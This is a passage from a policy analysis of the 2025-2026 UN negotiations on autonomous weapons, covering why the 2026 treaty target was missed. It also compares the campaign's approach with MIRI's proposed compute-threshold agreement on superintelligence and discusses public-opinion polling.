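Two days later, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what was left the "minimum substantive basis" for going further and warned against more cuts.

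More cuts followed anyway. On the Friday evening, In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its official end, and the group adopted its report early on Saturday. Human Rights Watch said Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The table compares the result with the December draft.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | Text adopted in September 2026 |
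|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapons | Included | Kept, with new wording |
| Human judgement and control | Included | Kept |
| Ban on using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Included | Kept |
| Responsibility and accountability | Included | Kept |
| Design and development | Included | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Cut |
| International law beyond humanitarian law | Included | Cut |
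| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Missing, but restored by July 2026 | Cut |
| Ban on manufacture and transfer | Included, with exceptions | Cut |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Cut by July 2026 |
| Ban on targeting people | Missing | Missing |

The loss of rules on design and development may be the most serious. Rules that apply only to use take effect after an army has paid for a weapon and trained people to operate it, so it has a strong incentive to find the weapon lawful. Predictability and explainability also matter, because a commander who cannot tell why a system chose its last target has little basis for judging what it will choose next.

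Because the text omits ethics, it does not reflect the coalition's argument that machines should not kill people even where the law would permit it. The narrower legal scope also excludes police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime. That is true of both Human Rights Watch's description and the slightly wider one from In den Bosch, who later told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting that the text covered "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

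The definition fared better. On the last evening, In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot keep a weapon outside the definition by calling it defensive.

Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's executive director, described the confirmed need for human control as the decisive point. Türkiye's delegate had already put a much weaker reading on record, saying that the references to human control created no new legal standard and that the word "must" only reflected states' existing obligations. The text is not binding under either reading, so the disagreement will matter only if states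 turn the text into a treaty.

### Three weapons under two sets of rules

A ship's missile-defense gun finds incoming missiles by radar and fires within seconds, too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. Both the coalition's proposal and the September text would count it as an autonomous weapon but allow it, because the crew decides when to switch it on, it covers a small area around the ship, and it targets missiles. The crew would still have to keep it from firing at a passing airliner.

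A munition that circles for hours looking for radars is harder to judge. It attacks equipment, so the coalition's proposed ban on targeting people does not apply, even though a radar's operators may die in the strike. The judgment depends on whether the commander keeps meaningful control. A commander who releases it for thirty minutes over a stretch of coast that scouts have just checked probably does, but one who releases it for six hours over a whole province cannot know what will be next to each radar by the end. The coalition's proposal would allow the munition under limits on time and area, provided that it can be kept within them.

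The September text leads to a similar answer but gives it less support. It requires users to be able to anticipate and limit the munition's effects, and Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on time and area among the cuts. However, the text no longer requires the munition to be predictable or reliable, and a commander would need to know whether it is before setting those limits.

In den Bosch distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. The definition clearly covers a munition told to find any radar of a certain type. It does not seem to cover one sent against three radars that an officer has already identified, even if it flies for just as long.

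The third weapon is a drone that attacks people whose shape and body heat match a sensor profile. The coalition, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC would all ban it outright. Under the September text, a state may use it if the attack complies with humanitarian law, so it must not strike civilians or soldiers who are surrendering. The ICRC doubts that this is realistic, but a government that disagrees can make its own assessment, perhaps by arguing that only enemy fighters remain in a particular trench. The text provides no outside body to check that assessment.

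The two sets of rules therefore agree about the weapon navies already depend on, but not about the one the campaign most wants to stop. This helps explain how the text won consensus, and it is also why the coalition cannot treat it as a finished treaty.

### What publishing the elements achieved

The main achievement was a shared two-tier structure. By September 2026, Switzerland was judging the chair's draft partly by whether it kept "the essential logic of the two-tier approach". The coalition deserves only part of the credit, since the ICRC had promoted the same approach and the rolling text drew on governments' proposals. But by the end, delegates who wanted a treaty were arguing about what belonged in each tier, a much narrower question than whether to ban autonomous weapons as a class.

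A common text also gave governments something definite to support. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Some of that support may have been for an earlier draft. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that more than 70 states had already said by March that they would negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, which was then stronger than the version the group adopted. Austria and Human Rights Watch both disliked the cuts but thought the final version was enough to start from.

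The same detail gave opponents specific wording to remove. In 2025 the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations resisted and kept the word "control" in the text, but they had to spend time defending a principle that most of them had accepted years earlier. In the same session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

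As in 2023, the consensus rule favoured the states that were willing to go without a report. States that wanted a treaty needed the report as a step towards one, so they had a reason to accept each deletion. Neither Russia nor Türkiye dropped its opposition to new binding rules in return for the deletions.

The campaigners were also counting on negotiations. Docherty told states that a ban on targeting people could wait until then, and the coalition likewise accepted a text without the ban as a starting point, while insisting that negotiators would have to add it. This was reasonable in August, when a negotiating mandate still looked possible. But Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the mandate the experts received in November only allows them to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The coalition had postponed its central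 demand until negotiations that it did not get. It can still ask for the ban in the expert group, but it will be asking states to add a major prohibition to a text that they accepted without one.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

MIRI's draft has a more drastic purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

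Its first article prohibits states from developing or deploying superintelligence and from allowing anyone in their territory to do so. On its own, this would have the same timing problem as red lines, since a developer might find out too late. The draft therefore restricts activities that lead towards superintelligence, above all large training runs. It sets compute thresholds in floating-point operations, which are basic calculations:

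- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is prohibited.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train a model without permission.

MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could keep improving a powerful model built before the agreement.

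These limits are strict. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the prohibited level, and about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models trained with less computation, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, still used four and five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

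To support the thresholds, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the capacity of sixteen H100s at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore fairly easily exceed the reporting threshold without reporting the run, but would struggle to carry out a prohibited one.

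The draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these advances would let developers do more with the same number of operations. It permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. No version of the rolling text went nearly as far, but Türkiye still asked that the record show that nothing in the September report limited legitimate research and development.

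MIRI's draft and its companion differ on who would make decisions. MIRI's draft has an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, that acts by unanimity. The companion has a fifteen-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and takes most decisions by majority vote. Giving two countries a veto is more workable than giving one to each of 128, as the CCW does, but it leaves other countries little influence. Majority voting avoids the CCW's problem, but the United States and China might well refuse to join a body that could outvote them.

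Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist. The companion draft says that it was not written by policymakers or experts in international law, and that its numbers are guesses that need further study.

### Human control or compute?

A limit defined by human control depends on how people use a machine. The same radar-hunting munition can be acceptable on one mission and unacceptable on the next. A compute threshold, by contrast, applies before a model exists, regardless of who will use it or why.

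The compute threshold is more precise than a requirement for human control. Two engineers with the same records should be able to agree, within a margin of error, on whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, whereas states have discussed human control for more than a decade and still disagree about what it requires. The threshold also lets a regulator act before the danger appears, which is essential if no one could correct a superintelligent system.

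The weakness of a compute threshold is that it does not describe anything people fear. Most people can see why a machine should not decide alone to kill someone. A threshold of 10^24 operations is much harder to explain, because there is no principled reason to ban that many and allow half as many. The threshold would also stop harmless models, and it would need regular revision as training methods improve, whereas the principle of human control can stay the same when the technology changes.

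A precise AI treaty could be diluted too. Opponents of the rolling text had to remove its provisions phrase by phrase, and other delegations noticed. With MIRI's draft, negotiators could leave every article in place and raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, which would let developers train new models on the scale of GPT-4. Before campaigners publish a compute threshold, they should decide how high it could go before the treaty was no longer worth having.

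The two approaches partly overlap. The companion draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like the CCW definition, this depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended. But nobody could safely test a superintelligence for that ability the way an army can test a weapon on a range. The draft avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer meant to build.

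The CCW's parties adopted the September elements by consensus, and most were ready to negotiate a treaty from them, while MIRI's draft has no known government sponsor. MIRI's draft is far more complete, so the quality of drafting does not explain the difference in government support. The rolling text came from an expert group to which governments had given a chair, meeting time and the task of formulating elements. The coalition and the ICRC could therefore take their proposals to a group that was already drafting. No body of states has instructions to draft limits on frontier AI.

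MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement in one step. Its *Summary* suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A short text on one of those early steps would be easier for a government to sponsor than MIRI's full agreement, which is more than fifty pages long with its appendices.

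Frontier AI negotiators would also have much less existing law to fall back on than the expert group did. When delegations could not agree on a new rule for autonomous weapons, they could usually agree to restate humanitarian law. That made consensus possible, but it meant that much of the text added little to existing law. No comparable body of international law limits the training of AI models.

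## Why was the 2026 target missed?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, they had not agreed to start negotiating one. The Geneva conference in November was their last chance to start. Finishing on time had already become very unlikely three years earlier, when the parties to the CCW gave their expert group a programme of work that ran until 2026 and included no negotiations.

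### What Guterres asked for

News reports differ on the target set by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gives 2026 as his deadline for "launching negotiations". *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, reports that he wanted states to ban the weapons before 2026.

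Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for concluding a treaty, not for starting negotiations. In July 2023, the United Nations policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* carried his recommendation that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". It would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, issued the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, which urged world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The sentence mentions both launching and concluding negotiations, which may explain the confusion about the date.

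After the Geneva conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said Guterres had wanted a treaty "negotiated and even concluded before the end of this year" (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

As the 2026 deadline approached, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went from asking for a treaty to asking for negotiations to start. In August 2024 he was calling for a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots new UN report urges treaty 2026* (2024). Two years later, he and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their appeal, writing that "negotiations must begin now" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 16 November, in a video message to the Geneva conference, he asked governments to "move towards negotiating" a treaty, according to Hürriyet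 Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How three years went by

A month after the joint appeal, the CCW's parties met and told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument, meet for ten days a year, and report to the Review Conference in 2026. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the CCW would be "working all the way to 2026 without negotiating such a legal response". The coalition was right, because a group that reports in the autumn of 2026 cannot lead to a finished treaty by December.

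The parties had left room to go faster by asking the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An early finish would have left a year for negotiations, if the parties had then agreed at their annual meeting to open them. But the group used all three years, and the 2025 annual meeting was not set up to take a big decision. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and fixed the dates for 2026.

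In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, told Reuters that states would realistically miss the deadline. He also pointed out that the deadline was outside the remit of his talks (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). Guterres and Spoljaric had set the deadline, but governments had never accepted it and had instead set themselves the task of producing a report in 2026.

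The states that wanted a treaty by 2026 kept the talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where three years was too little time because negotiations could not begin without the consent of the treaty's opponents. Human Rights Watch urged these states in August 2024 to open negotiations outside the CCW to meet the deadline, but the sponsors of the General Assembly resolutions chose to wait for the expert group. Willing states negotiating on their own would have had enough time. The landmine treaty took fourteen months from Canada's invitation in October 1996 to the signing ceremony in December 1997.

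### How many states wanted a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists quoted several figures for "support" in the autumn of 2026, and these figures measured different things. The coalition had its own tally, while Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gave a narrower one.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 | States that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument |
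| 76, including 70 CCW parties | Human Rights Watch, September 2026 | States that support moving to negotiations, with the expert group's text as the basis |
| 163 | First Committee vote, 29 October 2026 | States that voted for a resolution calling for negotiations |
| About 100 | Africanews, November 2026 | Countries that backed the need to regulate weapons with little or no human oversight |

The coalition's figure of 130 is a running total based on governments' statements, and such totals vary with who is counting. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named 40 countries that had called for new international law, including China, which wanted the law to cover only the use of the weapons. The same month, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said about 60 countries favoured a ban.

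The figure of 76 is smaller but more useful, because these governments had endorsed a next step and a starting text. It was also still growing, since the coalition had counted just over 70 states in August, 66 of them CCW parties.

The vote of 163 was the largest show of support and also the hardest to interpret. According to Excélsior, five states voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote took place in the First Committee, though some outlets described it as a vote of the General Assembly. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

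After the Geneva conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross described the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument", which is firmer than the 2025 phrase, "with a view to future negotiations". But an instrument need not be binding, which may be why at least 33 of the states that voted for the resolution are not on the coalition's list of treaty supporters.

The sponsors lost no support overall by making the firmer request. The 2025 resolution had received 156 votes in committee, seven fewer than the firmer one. This suggests that, by the end, Austria and its partners had been more cautious than they needed to be. It does not prove that they could have asked for negotiations sooner, since by October 2026 the expert group had finished its text and negotiation was the obvious next step.

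China's abstention left its position open. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the newspaper that China is deliberately ambiguous, saying it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured. Other governments have blocked such an instrument, so China has not had to say when that will be.

Support shrank as the question became more specific. At the start of the Geneva conference, at least 50 countries, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, wanted a strict timetable for agreeing binding rules, according to *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report carried by WGCU. Fifty countries would be plenty to start a treaty, but in the CCW a single objection was enough to stop them.

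### The week in Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the Review Conference with a proposal to launch negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaigners wanted a legally binding result within a year. In early October, the United States had made a counter-offer of five years to draw up a non-binding instrument.

In a separate dispute before the conference, Russia was fighting over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Excélsior reported that the dispute might prevent the meeting from going ahead. On the first day, 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda and delayed the proceedings, according to another NPR report, KIOS's *Killer robots*.

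Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, which is one of the main purposes of a review conference. Nakamitsu called this "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict. When decisions require consensus, a dispute about something else can therefore hold up a treaty. Supporters of the seven-state proposal had five days to win over the United States and Russia, and they lost part of that time to a dispute that changing the text on autonomous weapons could not have settled.

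On the opening day, diplomats were already discussing a longer negotiating period, after which each state could decide whether to treat the rules as binding. They agreed to something similar at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as the Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, explained. The word used in English was "elaborate", and the expert group has until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol.

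Both sides gave something up. The United States accepted two years instead of five, and the seven states got no commitment to negotiate. Neither side got the decision it wanted on whether the result would be binding. On balance, leaving that question open favored the opponents of a binding result, including the United States, because they can withhold their consent again later.

### Does "elaborate" mean progress?

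The CCW's parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a decision quoted in a 2022 United Nations document. Human Rights Watch called that mandate vague. What the group must produce has since changed from "possible measures" to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now to an instrument.

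"Elaborate" can also mean to negotiate a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated one. Thöni was relying on this sense when he announced, as Anews reported, that the CCW had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". But unlike the cybercrime committee, which knew from the beginning that it was writing a convention, the expert group does not know what kind of instrument it is writing.

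Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Nakamitsu was more guarded. She spoke of a glass half full or half empty and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open". She urged governments to start work the following Monday on the strongest instrument they could get.

The Red Cross committee regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk. Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

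Thöni and the campaigners disagreed mainly because they compared the outcome with different things. Thöni compared it with more than ten years of discussion without an agreement to write anything, and as conference president he had a reason to present the conference as a success. The campaigners compared it with what most governments had said they would accept. Their comparison is the better test of whether the target could have been met, but Thöni's is relevant to what happens next.

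By 2028 the expert group could have a complete draft, with articles on how states join and when the treaty takes effect. Governments could use that draft in any forum, but the CCW may not adopt it. If the group's recommendation on legal status needs consensus, as all its earlier work did, Russia and the United States can remove the word "binding" in 2028 as easily as they kept out the word "negotiate" in 2026.

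Delay also does harm that a later treaty cannot undo. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are accessible, and that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build them. If she is right, the number of owners will keep growing while the experts meet. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also complained about the slow pace, saying that "diplomats are very slow."

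### The routes still open

Governments that want a treaty sooner can use Article 8 of the CCW to call a negotiating conference. This requires 65 parties, and they nominally have enough, since 70 have said they support moving to negotiations.

The margin is thin, however, and the proposal would fail if six of the 70 held back. It is also easier to support negotiations in a statement than to answer yes to a formal letter from the Secretary-General when the United States and Russia are both urging a refusal. And some of the 70 may feel they should let the expert work finish, since they have just agreed to two more years of it.

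Even a successful proposal might not get rid of the veto. Under Article 8, a majority can convene the conference, but the article does not specify that a majority can adopt the protocol. It refers only to agreement with the full participation of the states that attend. Russia or the United States could attend and insist on the CCW's usual practice of consensus. Supporters would then have to vote on the rules of procedure before they could discuss any weapons. They should expect this dispute, though they would have a good argument, because a procedure that a majority can start makes little sense if one state can end it.

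The General Assembly is a safer route in this respect because it can set up a conference and settle its rules by majority vote. The October resolution called for negotiations, but a mandate would also have to set their place, dates and funding. The First Committee next meets in the autumn of 2027, so negotiations by this route probably could not begin before 2028 unless Austria's group asked the Assembly to act outside the normal cycle.

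A stand-alone process would be quickest, since any one government can start it, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch had been recommending one since 2021, but In den Bosch had warned in March of the risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference failed. They disagree about whether a treaty is worth having if the main producers of the weapons don't join.

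The Los Angeles Times and Anews reports on the end of the conference mention no government that had begun to pursue any of these routes. The Red Cross committee came closest to asking for a specific route when it told states that they "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states", but it didn't say which way. The coalition had already named Article 8 as its fallback, so its members at least have a request ready for the 70 governments.

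The new mandate makes all three routes harder to use. Any government that wants to avoid a dispute with Washington can now say that the expert group is developing an instrument and should be given time to finish. Campaigners might respond by asking governments to commit now to conditional action, such as submitting an Article 8 proposal if the group has no complete binding draft by the end of 2027.

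### Did the deadline help?

The rush of activity in the final year suggests that the deadline had an effect. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, and a year later 76 supported moving to negotiations. In the same period, the sponsors in the General Assembly strengthened their request, and seven governments submitted a formal proposal in Geneva.

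But the Review Conference fell in the same year, and it probably had more influence, because ministries prepare for a meeting at which their diplomats will have to take a decision but can ignore a date in a speech. The expert group's record supports this. It let the preferred date of 2025 pass, then stopped the clock on the last scheduled day of its last session so that it could adopt its report by the deadline in its mandate.

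Guterres's date was still useful to campaigners. It was short, it came from the head of the UN, and it let them press every government on what it was doing to meet the target. Within weeks, the coalition used the date to show that the 2023 mandate was inadequate. General Assembly resolutions repeated his appeal. Without the date, states could have described three more years of discussion as normal progress.

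The 2026 target also put pressure on the people who wanted to meet it, which added to the advantage that the consensus rule already gave Russia and the United States. When there is no alternative forum, opponents can use a target date to extract concessions. KIOS reported that tired negotiators defended the two-year mandate in November as better than nothing.

Campaigners also tend to present a deadline as the last chance to act. Supporters of controls told NPR that the Review Conference was the "last best chance" to agree rules before it was too late. Such language helps to attract people to a conference, but it becomes awkward once the deadline is missed, because there is little reason to work for 2028 if 2026 really was the last chance. The coalition avoided the worst of this problem by naming a fallback in advance.

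### Deadlines for AI

Frontier AI campaigners have already set their own deadline. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories, who included Nobel laureates and prominent AI researchers, wanted the red lines to be operational and strongly enforced.

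That target was far more ambitious than Guterres's target for weapons. It allowed fifteen months, while his allowed more than three years, and at the start there was no draft text and no body of states had a mandate to write one. In late November 2026 governments still had no such agreement, and Guterres was still asking them to build a framework for reaching one.

On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, the UN chief spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. According to The Brussels Times, he urged states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gave the deadline as within a year. These deadlines could differ by a month or so. It would be worth settling the exact date now, given how much confusion "by 2026"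 later caused.

The word "framework" is a more serious ambiguity. In 2023 Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument on weapons, so it was clear in 2026 that the target had been missed. A framework for AI could be a treaty, a declaration or a new committee. In September President Trump gathered leading technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. A government could offer something similar at the international level and claim to have delivered a framework. The looser request is therefore more likely to be met, but meeting it would prove less.

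Guterres's weapons target and his term both end in 2026, so he could repeat the target every year and press for it in the final week. Someone else will have to defend the AI deadline, and his successor may have other priorities. Campaigners could depend less on one official by persuading a group of governments to adopt the date, preferably in a General Assembly resolution that also names the body responsible for the work. The expert group met its 2026 deadline because states had given it a date and a task.

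The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May 2027, and the next regular session of the General Assembly opens that September. To meet the Barbados deadline, a government would need to circulate a draft of such a resolution at the Dialogue and have it ready for a vote soon after the session opens. If it waited until September to begin, it would be as late as the seven states in Geneva, which asked for negotiations to start in the year Guterres had hoped they would finish.

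## Which of the campaign's framings carry over?

Stop Killer Robots has described autonomous weapons in four main ways: as killer robots, as weapons outside meaningful human control, as a form of digital dehumanisation, and as machines that cross a moral line by deciding to kill. "Human control" has moved most easily into the debate about frontier AI, although it usually means control of an AI system there, whereas the coalition means control of an attack. The moral line is harder to transfer because the main argument for limiting frontier AI is a prediction that people will lose control of it, and better engineering could weaken that prediction.

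### Four descriptions of the same weapons

The name "killer robots" gets attention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots" in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and UN News' *Guardrails urgently needed for AI on the battlefield, warns Guterres* (2025) used the term in reporting his speech to the Security Council a year earlier. Governments use the duller term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in their documents.

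This kind of publicity can mislead people. Russell objects to the name for this reason, and complains that journalists kept illustrating the subject with the robots from the Terminator films. Readers concluded that the weapons were science fiction, or that the danger was a machine that became conscious and hated people. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Its images gradually replaced the Terminators in news stories.

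The framing of "meaningful human control" gave diplomats something to require. Docherty (2018) told governments that requiring such control over a weapon's critical functions was "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". A government could therefore support the principle without calling for a ban, and many did. In 2019, the coalition commissioned a poll in ten European countries. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that all ten countries' governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but none was working for a new treaty. The ICRC also adopted the language of human control, and states eventually put a version of it into the expert group's text.

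Digital dehumanisation is the coalition's term for technology that reduces people to data and then acts on that data. The term covers both a drone that matches a body to a target profile and software that sorts people for police or border guards, so it gives people who work on digital rights a reason to care about weapons. The ban on targeting people, which the ICRC also supports, is the rule that follows most directly from this framing.

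The moral line gives a reason for prohibition that does not depend on how well the weapons work. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch called the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines an attack on human dignity. Guterres called such machines "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" in 2019. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR in November 2026 that better technology could not solve the problem and called it "a moral red line that we cannot cross".

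Pope Leo backed the ICRC's call for binding rules within a year, as KIOS reported. Some less likely supporters have also accepted the moral argument. Russell notes that in 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called delegating decisions to kill "fundamentally wrong". A year later General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives.

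### Accuracy or dignity?

The campaign's early material put more weight on accuracy. When Human Rights Watch first wrote to Russell in 2013, it warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. The legal rule behind this example is the principle of distinction, which forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot tell civilians from fighters.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), agreed that machines could not yet reliably tell civilians from soldiers, but thought this was a poor argument for a ban. If engineers eventually built a weapon that could, campaigners who had relied on accuracy would have no objection left. Until then, they would keep getting drawn into arguments about hypothetical machines. The accuracy argument also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians. Opponents could therefore offer to confine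 the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas, and campaigners would end up with a rule about where the weapons can be used instead of a ban.

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to put human dignity first. In their view, a person must make any decision to kill, whether the victim is a civilian or a soldier, because a machine has no idea what taking a life means. They answered several objections:

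- **Dignity is vague.** So are proportionality and unnecessary suffering, and the law of war depends on both.
- **A dead soldier is equally dead whoever decided to kill him.** The decision still matters to the victim, whom a machine does not recognise as human, and even more to a society that no longer has to face the act of killing.
- **The CCW deals with humanitarian law, where dignity carries less weight.** Campaigners can take the argument to other forums, such as the General Assembly.

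Later events have supported both sides of that last exchange. The CCW's experts cut ethics from their text, but delegates in New York were willing to discuss it.

Other critics doubt that autonomy makes the difference. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) pointed out that nobody expects existing weapons to reflect morally, and suggested that people could do this when they design a weapon or authorise its use. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the machine itself to have a conscience. Rosert and Sauer, however, want a person to make each decision to kill, and the answer is less convincing against them because a designer cannot know years in advance whom the weapon will kill.

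The more difficult objection is that precise weapons may save civilians. At the CCW, American and British delegates argued that automated target identification could improve "speed, precision, and accuracy". If they are right, a ban based on dignity would sometimes require an army to use a soldier who makes more fatal mistakes than the machine would. The dignity argument still applies as the technology improves, but people who rely on it must accept more deaths that the machines would have prevented.

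Russell replied that the delegates had assumed armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. He argued that if the weapons are cheap and need no operators, more groups will use them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, so civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate. The ICRC adds that promoters often promise more precise weapons, yet today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Both replies are reasonable, but they are predictions about consequences, and someone who cares only about saving lives should want to see them tested. The view that a machine must never decide to kill does not depend on them.

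Russell doubted that accuracy or morality would move the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He told the CCW in 2015 that autonomous weapons need no supervision, so a million small ones could attack at once from a shipping container, which would make them cheap weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and the British did not, probably because they wanted to keep their military advantage. No framing the campaigners have tried has yet changed the main opponents' position.

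### What the polls measured

The coalition's best-known evidence of public support comes from three surveys by the polling company Ipsos. In each, Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Opposition was 56 per cent in January 2017 and 61 per cent in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019).

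The last survey ran from November 2020 to January 2021 and covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again reported 61 per cent opposed, with 21 per cent in favour. India was the only country with a majority in favour (56 per cent). In ten of the countries, including China, India and Russia, respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so the results there are weak evidence of what poorer and rural people think.

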